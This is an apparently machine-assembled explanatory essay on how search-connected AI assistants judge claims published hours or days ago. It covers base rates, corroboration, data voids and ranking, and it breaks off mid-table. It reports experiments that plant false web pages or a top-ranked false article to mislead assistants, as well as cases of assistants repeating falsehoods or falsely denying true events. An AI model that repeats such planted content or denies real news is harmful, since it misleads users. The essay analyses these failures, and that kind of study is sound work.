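# How AI assistants should treat claims that appeared only days ago

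## What is a fresh claim, and why do assistants now meet so many?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer partly from their training and partly from web pages they fetch when a user asks a question. On very recent matters they make two opposite mistakes, repeating false claims and denying true ones. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, put a page about an invented hot-dog-eating contest on a personal website, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In January 2026, hours after US forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that the raid had not happened, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

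Each case involves a *fresh claim*, a factual claim that first appeared hours or days ago and that nobody has yet independently checked. Last night's football result is recent but not fresh in this sense, because the league and a stadium full of witnesses settled it at the final whistle. An allegation that surfaced this morning about a minister's conduct in 1998 is fresh because the claim is new, even though the conduct is decades old. A claim stays just as fresh when fifty websites copy one unverified post, because copying the post doesn't check it.

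People easily confuse fresh claims with three other things, each of which calls for different handling.

One is an old fact that has changed, such as who holds an office. A model may have learned the name of a prime minister who has since left. The world has a settled answer, official pages carry it, and the model's copy is merely out of date, so looking it up solves the problem. A fresh claim has no settled answer to look up. (The two do meet for a few hours, on the day the office changes hands.)

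A forecast differs from a fresh claim because nothing has happened yet that anyone could check, so the sensible reply is a probability. A headline can contain both. "Company to cut 5,000 jobs" includes a forecast about the jobs and a fresh claim that the company has decided to cut them. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events, gives its human annotators a separate label for entries that describe a prediction rather than an event. Its labels also distinguish a "fabricated" event from an "unverifiable" one, though "fabricated" covers both events that did not occur and events that no credible source confirms. That works for annotators looking back on questions whose outcomes are known, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a claim three hours old, because many true claims have no credible confirmation that early.

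Some claims that seem fresh are old falsehoods that have resurfaced, such as a flood photograph from another year or a conspiracy story with a new date on it. A rebuttal may already exist, and a model may have read it in training. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives some idea of how much that helps. The study showed a language model 800 AI-written false claims about eight events that took place after the model's training, and asked on what grounds it could judge each one. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, the model reported no reliable basis for judging 55–63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum the figure was 17%, because conspiracy stories about the Forum had circulated for years.

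### What a model knows, and what search adds

A language model learns from a huge body of text that its developer collects up to some point. The model's *training cutoff* is the date after which little or none of that text was written. CJR reports that the version of ChatGPT Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid.

A model's stated training cutoff is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model whose answers disclaimed knowledge of anything from November 2023 onward, yet included information about a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi once the prompt suggested a November cutoff. According to the paper, a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. This hardly matters for fresh claims, because developers need months to train and test a model, so a claim from the day before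 yesterday lies beyond the cutoff of any model the public can use. A model relying only on its memory can be expected to do worse on such claims. *RealFactBench* (2025), which tested fact-checking on an earlier generation of models that included Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, found that performance dropped sharply when models trained on earlier data had to judge claims from 2025.

Web search is the industry's remedy. A *search-connected assistant* is a chatbot or agent that can fetch web pages and answer from them. The software first decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the software sends one or more queries to a search engine and gives the model text from some of the results, along with the user's question, to write an answer from. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The search does not change the model itself, so the model no longer has the retrieved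 news in the next conversation. Because searching costs money and takes time, assistants reserve it for questions that seem to need it. CJR notes that the companies do not disclose how their systems decide.

Search gives a model text to read but no independent way to check it. A model has a great deal of stored knowledge that contradicts a page saying light travels slower than sound, but none that contradicts a page saying a finance minister resigned on Tuesday. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) draws on a bank of 10,280 invented facts and sorts them by how strongly they conflict with what a model already believes. It puts facts dated after the model's training cutoff in a separate category because the model there "has no prior to overcome".

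General knowledge can still rule out some fresh claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* used 240 of its 800 false claims in its main experiment. The model had reported that it had no reliable basis for judging 108 of them and that general knowledge was enough to refute 122, much as one can dismiss a story about implanted microchips without following the news. Nine more matched a familiar conspiracy pattern, and the model claimed to recall specific facts about only one. These counts rely on the model's own account of its grounds, which may be too favourable. Even taken at face value, they suggest that background knowledge helps refute outlandish claims but does little against a false report of a plausible resignation or product recall. It can also mislead, because some real events, such as the capture of a sitting president, are outlandish too.

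For most fresh claims, an assistant can only compare pages with other pages, and nearly all the pages that bear directly on a two-day-old claim are at most two days old. Older pages can help it check the background, such as whether a minister named in the claim exists or whether the outlet has a record of making things up, but not what happened two days ago.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure in *LiveFact* of how quickly usable pages arrive. They collected 737 events from the World section of Google News in November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini model write 4,392 claims about them, some true, some false and some ambiguous. Human annotators judged whether the evidence available at three moments was enough to decide each claim. With evidence from at least three days before the headline, 3,698 claims were undecidable. With evidence up to the day of the headline, the number fell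 to 1,598, and three days later it was 1,489. These totals include 1,473 claims that o4-mini had written to be ambiguous. Among the other claims, roughly three quarters were undecidable beforehand, about 4% on the day of the headline, and under 1% three days later.

This is encouraging, but it comes from easy cases. Many reporters cover the stories that lead a world news page, and a full day's evidence hides any confusion from earlier in the day. A claim that starts on a single obscure page may never be checked.

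### False acceptance and false denial

The hot-dog page is a case of *false acceptance*, which means treating a false fresh claim as true. The Venezuelan answer is a case of *false denial*, which means treating a true fresh claim as false, fictional or a trick. An assistant can make either error without saying outright that a claim is true or false. It accepts a claim when it repeats it in a summary without comment, and it denies a claim when it tells a user that the question must rest on a hoax.

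| | Assistant treats the claim as true | Assistant treats the claim as false |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct | False denial |
| **Claim is false** | False acceptance | Correct |

The assistant does not know which row it is in. It has only the evidence, and it must decide how much is enough. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 fresh claims come in, 80 true and 20 false, and each appears on at least one web page. An assistant that believes any single page accepts all 100, which makes 20 false acceptances and no false denials. Suppose it instead accepts only claims that three separate outlets report and treats the rest as false, and that 50 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones meet this standard. False acceptances fall from 20 to 2, but the other 30 true claims become false denials, so total errors rise from 20 to 32. The stricter rule is still better if a false acceptance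 does more than about 1.7 times the harm of a false denial (30 divided by 18), and worse otherwise.

Real systems show the same trade-off. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that language models asked to identify fabricated news passages labeled the fabrications correctly but also labeled nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Only better evidence, or better use of it, reduces both.

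In the invented example, though, the 30 false denials arise only because the assistant treats "three outlets have not reported this" as "this is false". It could have called those claims unconfirmed, a third answer that fits neither column of the table. But an assistant that called every claim unconfirmed would never be wrong and would be no use to anyone who wanted the news.

### How many people ask

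Most people still do not use AI assistants for news, but the share who do is growing quickly. The newest US figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults in the last week of August 2026 (sample size from Atske (2026), *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Fifteen percent said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Another 20% do so rarely, and 65% never do. Only 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

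These numbers supersede those in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which in June put the share at about 10% of Americans and closer to 15% of news consumers under 25 worldwide. For young people, the better current figure is 17%, from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). In that international survey, 10% of all respondents used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% in 2025. Among the oldest group, 5% did.

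Surveys that word the question differently give different levels, so it is safer to compare each survey with its own earlier results. Pew's February 2026 survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), listed news among several uses of chatbots and got 13%. The two-point difference from the August figure is not evidence of growth. The longest consistent series covers six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share using AI for news in those countries rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Weekly use of AI for any purpose reached 51% in the same countries, up from 34% a year before.

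News use is probably too narrow a measure of how often assistants encounter fresh claims. Someone who asks whether a car model is under recall, or what a company has just announced, may run into a fresh claim without thinking of the question as news. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025.

Far more people read AI answers they never asked for, at the top of search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. That figure overstates exposure to fresh claims because, according to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off its AI summaries for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories. A rule like that would not stop a new falsehood about a subject that nobody classes as news, such as hot dogs.

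People who get news from chatbots often want judgements that are hard to make about fresh claims. Across 45 markets, 35% of these users told the Reuters Institute that they ask for the latest news, and 33% that they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. Simon reports that 72% of AI news users trusted the answers, but in Haner's figures, 57% of Americans who ever get news this way say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes.

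Some people who get news from chatbots check the original story. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to it from a chatbot. The figure for search engines was 19%, but only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is roughly half of those who could have clicked. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click through.

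An AI agent carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. Its user has less chance to do such checking, because the agent may read a page and act on it before the user has seen the page or the action. In Simon's nine-country survey, 14% of respondents had used an agent for a real task in the previous week.

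## Does being new make a claim less likely to be true?

Many early claims turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to say how many because researchers have mostly studied claims that somebody already had reason to doubt. Their results are better evidence of how long it takes to establish the truth than of how often new claims are false.

### Rumours during breaking news

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, collected tweets about nine events from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Germanwings crash and a story that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto. Journalists on the team reviewed 7,507 of the more heavily retweeted posts and judged 2,695 of them to be rumours, meaning stories that circulated before anyone had verified them. Once the facts had emerged, the journalists marked each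 rumour as true, false or never verified and, where they could, identified the tweet that settled it.

The team then studied a random sample of 330 rumour threads, each made up of a tweet and its replies. Of these, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 stayed unverified. So 70% of the threads that reached a *resolution*, the point at which good evidence settles whether a claim is true, were true. Depending on how many of the unverified rumours were true, the share for the whole sample could be from 48% to 79%. The share of new claims in general that are true is probably higher, because the journalists had set aside 4,812 posts that they did not consider rumours.

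True rumours were also resolved sooner. The median time from the first tweet was about 2 hours for true rumours and more than 14 hours for false ones, probably because a single official statement can confirm that something happened, while showing that it didn't can take much longer. When Vladimir Putin dropped out of public view in March 2015, rumours that he was ill or dead went on for ten days, until he spoke in public again. These medians rest on less evidence than the sample size suggests. The journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129 of the 227 resolved threads, and those threads came from about 41 separate stories, all on one platform a decade ago.

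In a much larger study, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. They found that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones. The data cannot supply the missing base rate either, because they include only stories that fact-checkers had ruled on, and fact-checkers tend to pick stories that look doubtful. But the result means that heavy sharing in the first hours is a poor sign of truth.

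Twitter users in the smaller study were no better at telling true rumours from false ones early on. Zubiaga and colleagues found that users tended to support every rumour while it was still unverified, and that retweeting peaked in the first minutes and faded within 20 minutes. News organisations wrote with more certainty and cited more evidence, but their posts were often unverified too and gave rise to false rumours.

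### First results in science

A scientific finding takes longer to check than a rumour, and an early one can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. Ioannidis (2008) reviews evidence that newly discovered effects look too large on average, even when they are real. This is largely because statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose a drug really lowers blood pressure by 4 points, and small trials give estimates anywhere from 0 to 8 by chance. If only results above 6 count as statistically significant, and journals mostly publish significant results, the first published trial will probably report an effect of more than 6. Larger trials later bring the estimate down towards 4.

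First results can also contradict each other sharply. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005), in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, tested the idea that the most extreme and most opposed results on a question come out early because investigators and editors find controversy attractive. They used meta-analyses, which pool studies on one question. In genetics, where a team can produce a new result quickly, studies disagreed most at the start and less later. Randomized trials, which take longer to run, did not show this pattern. Their conference paper, *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*, used 44 genetic meta-analyses covering 534 studies.

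In *Early evidence from meta-analyses of genetic risk factors is unreliable*, Trikalinos, Ntzani and colleagues asked whether a link between a gene and a disease will hold up if the first study finds it statistically significant, which is closer to the question an assistant faces. They looked at 55 meta-analyses covering 579 studies and concluded that the early evidence was unreliable.

Today a new finding usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that scientists post before peer review. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a study of retracted COVID-19 papers in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. If retractions came at a steady rate with a half-life of 29 days, a preprint that would eventually be retracted would have a 93% chance of lasting at least three days. Some flawed preprints are never retracted at all. A lack of objections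 in the first week is therefore very weak evidence that a preprint is sound.

### How much silence counts for

A simple model shows what to believe about a claim that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted. Let p be the probability that the claim is true at the moment it appears, judged from its source and content. Suppose that checkers confirm true claims at a steady rate a and refute false ones at a steady rate b. The chance that a true claim is still unconfirmed after time t is then e^(−at), and the chance that a false one is still unrefuted is e^(−bt). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after a time t with neither confirmation nor refutation are

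[p/(1 − p)] × e^(−at) / e^(−bt)

As an illustration, take p = 0.6 and borrow the Twitter medians as half-lives: 2 hours for true claims and 14 for false ones. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 40 are false. After 2 hours, 30 of the true claims and about 36 of the false ones are still unresolved, so an unresolved claim has about a 45% chance of being true. After 12 hours only one true claim is still waiting, alongside 22 false ones, and the chance has dropped to about 4%. (Whether 45% is enough to act on depends on what a mistake would cost.)

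In this model, a claim is not less likely to be true because it is new. A claim one minute old has a 60% chance of being true, and an older claim that is still unconfirmed deserves less belief. This matters for *recency skepticism*, the habit of giving a claim less credence because there has been little time to check it. It is reasonable to rank a new claim below one that has already passed a check, but it would be a mistake to infer that an unconfirmed claim becomes more credible with every day that nobody contradicts it.

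The answer depends heavily on a and b. The figures below all start from p = 0.6 and give the probability that a still-unresolved claim is true.

| Who is checking | At the start | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers confirm true claims quickly (half-life 2 hours) and refute false ones slowly (14 hours) | 60% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| The same, but with only a 50% chance that anyone is checking | 60% | 54% | 49% | 50% |
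| Nobody is checking | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Checkers refute false claims quickly (2 hours) and confirm true ones slowly (14 hours) | 60% | 73% | 90% | 98% |

If nobody is looking into a claim, a and b are both near zero, and an assistant learns nothing from silence, even after twelve hours. Reporters may never look into a post about a small-town dispute, or a claim in a *data void*, a search topic with few or no reliable pages.

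An assistant usually can't be sure whether anyone is checking a claim, and even moderate doubt about this changes the estimate a lot. If there is a 50% chance that someone is checking, the probability that the claim is true after 12 silent hours is about 50%, compared with 4% if someone is certain to be checking. That probability falls at first and then slowly rises, because a long silence suggests that nobody is checking. By the twelfth hour, the chance that someone is checking has fallen from 50% to about 19%. This version of the model may be more realistic than the simple one, since the journalists could find a tweet that settled the matter for only 129 of the 330 threads in the Twitter sample.

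Silence can also be evidence for a claim that would be easy to refute if it were false. In October 2014, someone posted that the footballer Michael Essien had contracted Ebola, and Essien denied it. A player can end a false rumour like this with one message, while a hospital might be slow to confirm a true one. If a day had passed without a denial, the rumour would have become more believable.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that checking speeds up when offices open and slows down at night. It also leaves out search delays. An assistant can't distinguish a confirmation that its search engine hasn't yet indexed from no confirmation at all. The 4% figure is therefore best read as the result for a claim that would certainly have drawn attention, checked by an assistant whose search is up to date.

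### Is age only a stand-in for checking?

Time appears in the formula only in the products at and bt, which measure how much checking has been done. Ten people who each check for an hour, without duplicating each other's work, do as much as one person who checks for ten hours, and a hundred years in which nobody checks add nothing. This supports the view that age is merely a stand-in for other information, and that someone who knew which checks a claim had passed, how its source came to know it and what the source stood to gain would learn nothing more from the date.

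Old claims that escaped scrutiny fit this view well. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on how much students learn. Other work cited the paper hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Everyone who cited the paper could have checked it, but citing it doesn't show that they did. Ioannidis (2005), a study of highly cited clinical research, found something similar among randomized trials. There was no detectable difference in citation rates between trials that held up and trials that later work contradicted or found to have overstated an effect. The trials that didn't hold up tended to be smaller, which a reader could have seen on the day of publication.

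The first claims about a subject may be less reliable for reasons other than a lack of checking, as the genetics results suggest, but this comes from being first rather than from being recent. If a small trial reported an exaggerated effect in 1998 and nobody has repeated it, the result is just as exaggerated today. Likewise, a hoax posted in the first hour after a disaster is no more reliable a week later if nobody has checked it. Once a reader allows for how a claim arose, knowing its date doesn't help them judge whether it is true.

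A stronger, more practical objection is that nobody ever has the full list of checks. An assistant can read an article but cannot see how many phone calls the editor made to confirm it, so the claim's age is useful as a rough estimate of how much checking has probably taken place. The estimate is fairly good for a plane crash, which investigators and reporters are sure to examine, but nearly worthless for an unusual claim about a private company. Age should matter less as the assistant learns more about the checking.

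### Mathematics as a test case

The difference between a new claim and an unchecked one is clearer in mathematics than in news, because a computer can now check some proofs completely on the day they appear. The mathematician writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

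On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's Claude model, and the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. Before then, the record of past claims suggested it was almost certainly wrong. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are mistaken.

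*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the theorem stated in Mathlib, not something easier under the same name. Several kernels accepted the proof, including some written independently in other programming languages. The volunteers did not choose these tests to suit the proof. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the tests match four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

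Most of the checking took only hours. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they finished on the day of release. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and by 19:06 a kernel written independently of Lean's own had accepted the whole proof.

A day of checking can outweigh more than a century of failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand announcements of this kind is right, and that the combined checks would pass a wrong proof one time in a million. If a proof passes these checks, the odds go from about 1,000 to 1 against it to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, and waiting another year would add very little confidence.

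A second proof came out on the same day. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo gave a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the work closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The hope had been to spend a year polishing the draft before announcing it, but Vakil now thought it best to release it as it was. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help find problems in it. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said that these problems would need to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Both proofs became public on the same day, so their age cannot explain why only one was secure within a day. Masullo's proof had even been reviewed for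 longer, but an expert reading 940 pages can miss errors that a kernel would catch.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much new claims can vary in quality within a single batch. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. One withdrawn paper's file name is dated 18 September, so the error apparently went unnoticed inside the company for more than two weeks and was then found within a day of publication.

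Three out of 722 is 0.4%, which is low for work one day old, though more errors could surface later. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, and call this normal for frontier mathematics research. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. At that date nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, which was the first of the tests that the Riemann proof later passed. An assistant that marked down all 722 manuscripts equally for being new would have ignored whether each one had a Lean proof and what that proof covered, which was the most useful information it could have had.

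A Lean check verifies only what is in the Lean file. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof it accompanied. The formal proof can be sound even if the written argument has a gap. An assistant that summarised the written proof and added that a computer had checked it would overstate the evidence for its summary.

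A refutation can also be a new claim. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) recounts how many people amplified a supposed debunking of the Riemann proof. Someone who treats any published objection as decisive would have moved from a correct belief to a false one. The objection needed as much checking as the proof, which had already passed its checks.

### When the newer page is right

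Until 20 November 2026, every accurate page about the Riemann hypothesis described it as unproved. Those pages, written by good mathematicians over many decades, vastly outnumber the pages that report the proof. An assistant that prefers older and more numerous sources will wrongly answer that the hypothesis is still unproved.

Retractions have the same effect on a smaller scale. Readers need to know about a retraction issued yesterday, even though the paper itself may be years old. A team that included Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The chatbot was running on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

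As a page gets older, people have more time to find mistakes in it, but the facts it describes also have more time to change. Suppose an office changes hands every four years on average, at a steady rate. A page that correctly names its holder today has a 22% chance of being out of date in a year, however carefully its author checked it. A page about who won an election in 2010 does not become outdated in this way, because the event is over. An assistant should therefore generally prefer the newest well-checked page for a claim about how things stand now. The date matters less for a claim about a past event, unless someone has since found new evidence.

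### Why ten copies count as one source

The most useful evidence an assistant can find for a new claim is *independent corroboration*, meaning support from a source that checked the claim itself instead of copying another report. Suppose a reporter who checks a claim backs it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. One such report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If the odds start even, the first report raises the probability to 80%. A second reporter who checks separately raises it to 94%, while one who only copies the first report leaves it at 80%.

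Suppose nine websites copy the first report without checking anything. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80%. An assistant that mistook the ten pages for ten separate checks would multiply by 4 ten times and get odds of about a million to one in favor of the claim.

Most outlets do something between checking a claim independently and copying it. An editor who would have rejected a shaky story adds a little support by running it. Two reporters who each call the same official have both done some checking, but if the official is wrong, both reports will be wrong. So for each pair of sources, an assistant needs to ask what single mistake could have misled them both.

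When dozens of volunteers compiled the Lean code for the Riemann proof and got the same output, they made it very unlikely that a faulty machine or a corrupted download had produced the result. But a bug in Lean's kernel would have misled all of them in the same way, and a hundred more volunteers would not have helped. So checking the proof with kernels written separately by other people was more useful than repeating the check with the original one.

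One person can produce many documents as easily as many websites. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes an author named Edward Mason who in 2026 posted dozens of manuscripts questioning the work of people who investigate scientific papers, including Bik. The research-sharing site ResearchGate listed 143 items under the name, 107 of them uploaded in four months. The preprint server SSRN listed 36 and had marked them all as withdrawn by 23 November. Anyone who searched for one of these investigators in September might have found many critical papers and mistaken one author's opinion for a widely shared one.

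Many reports of a claim count as one source if they all come from the same place, even a trusted one. Zubiaga and colleagues recall that in 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that a bombing at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The post unsettled US stock markets, but everyone who shared it was relying on the same hacked account.

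## How does a search-connected assistant come to repeat a page published yesterday?

Software chooses which pages an assistant sees before the assistant can judge whether ten reports come from one source. A false claim published yesterday reaches the user only if it gets through every step, from the decision to search to the writing of the answer. Each step can make the claim more or less likely to appear in the answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

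### Deciding to search and wording the query

An assistant can repeat a falsehood published yesterday only if it searches the web. If it answers from memory instead, it may wrongly deny what a new page reports. It is most likely to search when its model has little information about the subject, and often the web has little on that subject either.

A false page usually competes with many accurate ones in search results, but in a data void it has almost no competition, so it can come first whatever its quality. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who first described data voids in search engines, identified five situations that produce them. Breaking news is the most relevant to fresh claims. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searched for the town's name before officials had released any information, and found posts that falsely blamed left-wing groups.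 A void also forms when people coin a phrase, such as "crisis actors", and urge others to search for it. The other three are an old term that reputable writers have stopped using, an unusual wording for a familiar idea, and a loaded question that reliable sources have never addressed in those words.

A void can exist within a widely covered subject. The web has many pages about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy but few about a superyacht called My Legacy. Lawfare describes how fringe websites spread false stories that Zelenskyy had used stolen aid to buy this yacht and other luxury properties. When the company NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

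Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a controlled experiment on such voids. They invented 56 harmless false claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. After checking that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each claim, they published one web page about it. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. In 144 cases the assistant used the page's content and linked to it, in 5 it used the content without a link, and in 7 it only listed the page among its sources.

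Some kinds of void were easier to exploit than others. Claims attached to a recent event had the highest odds of appearing, about 3.6 times the average, while loaded questions that presupposed a conspiracy had the lowest, at about 0.3 times. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a recent date and a real event may help a false page, and that conspiracy questions may trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. They also tried one nonsensical claim about a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in only one of nine answers (11%). This is weak evidence that assistants are less likely to repeat a planted page when a topic already has heavy coverage.

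The user's wording affects the search query and therefore which pages come back. Across the three assistants, the planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, differences small enough to be chance. Vocabulary seems to matter more. Adding two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question raised the share from 31% to 39%. People who have heard a rumour in detail tend to repeat those details, which steers the search towards the rumour's source. An assistant could counter this by running another query that leaves the claim out, such as one about the aircraft at the airshow. This would bring in pages by people who had never heard the rumour, and who might have mentioned a row of red planes if there had been one.

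### Fetching

A search engine can only return a page it has found. Guerra and colleagues placed their pages on sites with three levels of visibility to search engines, and visibility affected the results more than anything else they varied. The table gives the share of answers in which the planted page appeared.

| Assistant | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
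| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

The low-visibility pages appeared in none of 135 answers. An unknown page on an unknown site is therefore fairly harmless until a search engine picks it up, but that may not take long, since Google had indexed all the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours. The researchers measured the assistants' answers only after they had become fairly stable, so the experiment cannot show how many of the pages would have reached users on the first day.

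Slow indexing also delays corrections. Suppose a rumour about a company appears at 8 a.m., the company denies it at noon, and the assistant's search engine takes six hours to index any new page. Between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m., the assistant will find the rumour but not the denial. If the denial appears only on a news site that bars AI crawlers, the assistant may never read it.

### Ranking

The search engine ranks the pages it finds, and in some systems a language model then reorders them by how well they answer the question. The order matters because the assistant may open only the first few. Search engines often favour recently updated pages, on the assumption that people want current information. This helps someone asking about this morning's earthquake, but it also gives new false claims an advantage in the ranking over older, better-checked pages.

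Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether the model adds its own preference for recent content. They took 129 search queries from two standard test collections and had seven models rank 100 passages for each. They then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the hundredth, one year apart, and had the models rank the list again. A model that ignored the dates would have kept roughly the same order, while one that ranked by date alone would have reversed it.

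All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average year of the top ten rose by between 0.82 years (Qwen2.5-72B on one collection) and 4.78 years (Llama 3 8B on the other). GPT-3.5 Turbo made the largest single change, moving one passage 95 places. Larger models generally moved passages less, and GPT-4o moved them about two places on average.

In this design, one year equals one place in the original ranking, so a shift of 4.78 years is what would happen if the passage in 58th place replaced the tenth and the other nine stayed in the top ten. That shift is small compared with the 90 years a complete reversal would have produced, but one new page is enough to introduce a falsehood to an assistant that reads ten.

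The dates may have caused only part of the measured shift, because the models may rank passages slightly differently whenever the text changes. The oldest dates were at the top of the list, so even random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer and the bottom ten older. Fang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on four open models, using pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They gave a 1980 date to the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other. The models reversed their choice in up to 25% of cases on average. This evidence is more direct, but some of the reversals could also have happened just because the text changed, since the researchers altered both passages and counted only switches towards the newer one.

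The seven models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the companies behind today's assistants don't disclose how they rank pages. The data-void experiment gives a small hint about newer systems. When Guerra and colleagues told the assistants that a topic was emerging and to look for newer discussions, the planted page appeared in 34% of answers, up from 31%. The increase came from Gemini and Sonar Pro, and ChatGPT's rate did not change.

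Preferring newer pages is sometimes sound, as the Riemann proof showed, but a publisher can put any date on a page or reset the date after fixing a typo. The date a search engine first saw the text is harder to fake and would better indicate how long other people have had to check it.

### Reading

Researchers at Stanford traced most of the errors in their tests of assistants to retrieval, but a model can also go wrong when the right pages are available. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) studied this using four invented miniature internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites in total. Because the laws and companies described there don't exist, a model can't remember anything about them and has to work from what it reads. Shah and Ozgur deliberately made 43% of the sites unreliable. They wrote questions with definite answers, discarded any that GPT-5 could answer without searching, and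 kept 587.

Each model answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results page. The accurate articles were still available, and the model could search and read for up to 100 rounds. One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million per violation. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the $2.5 million figure a common mistake.

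| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
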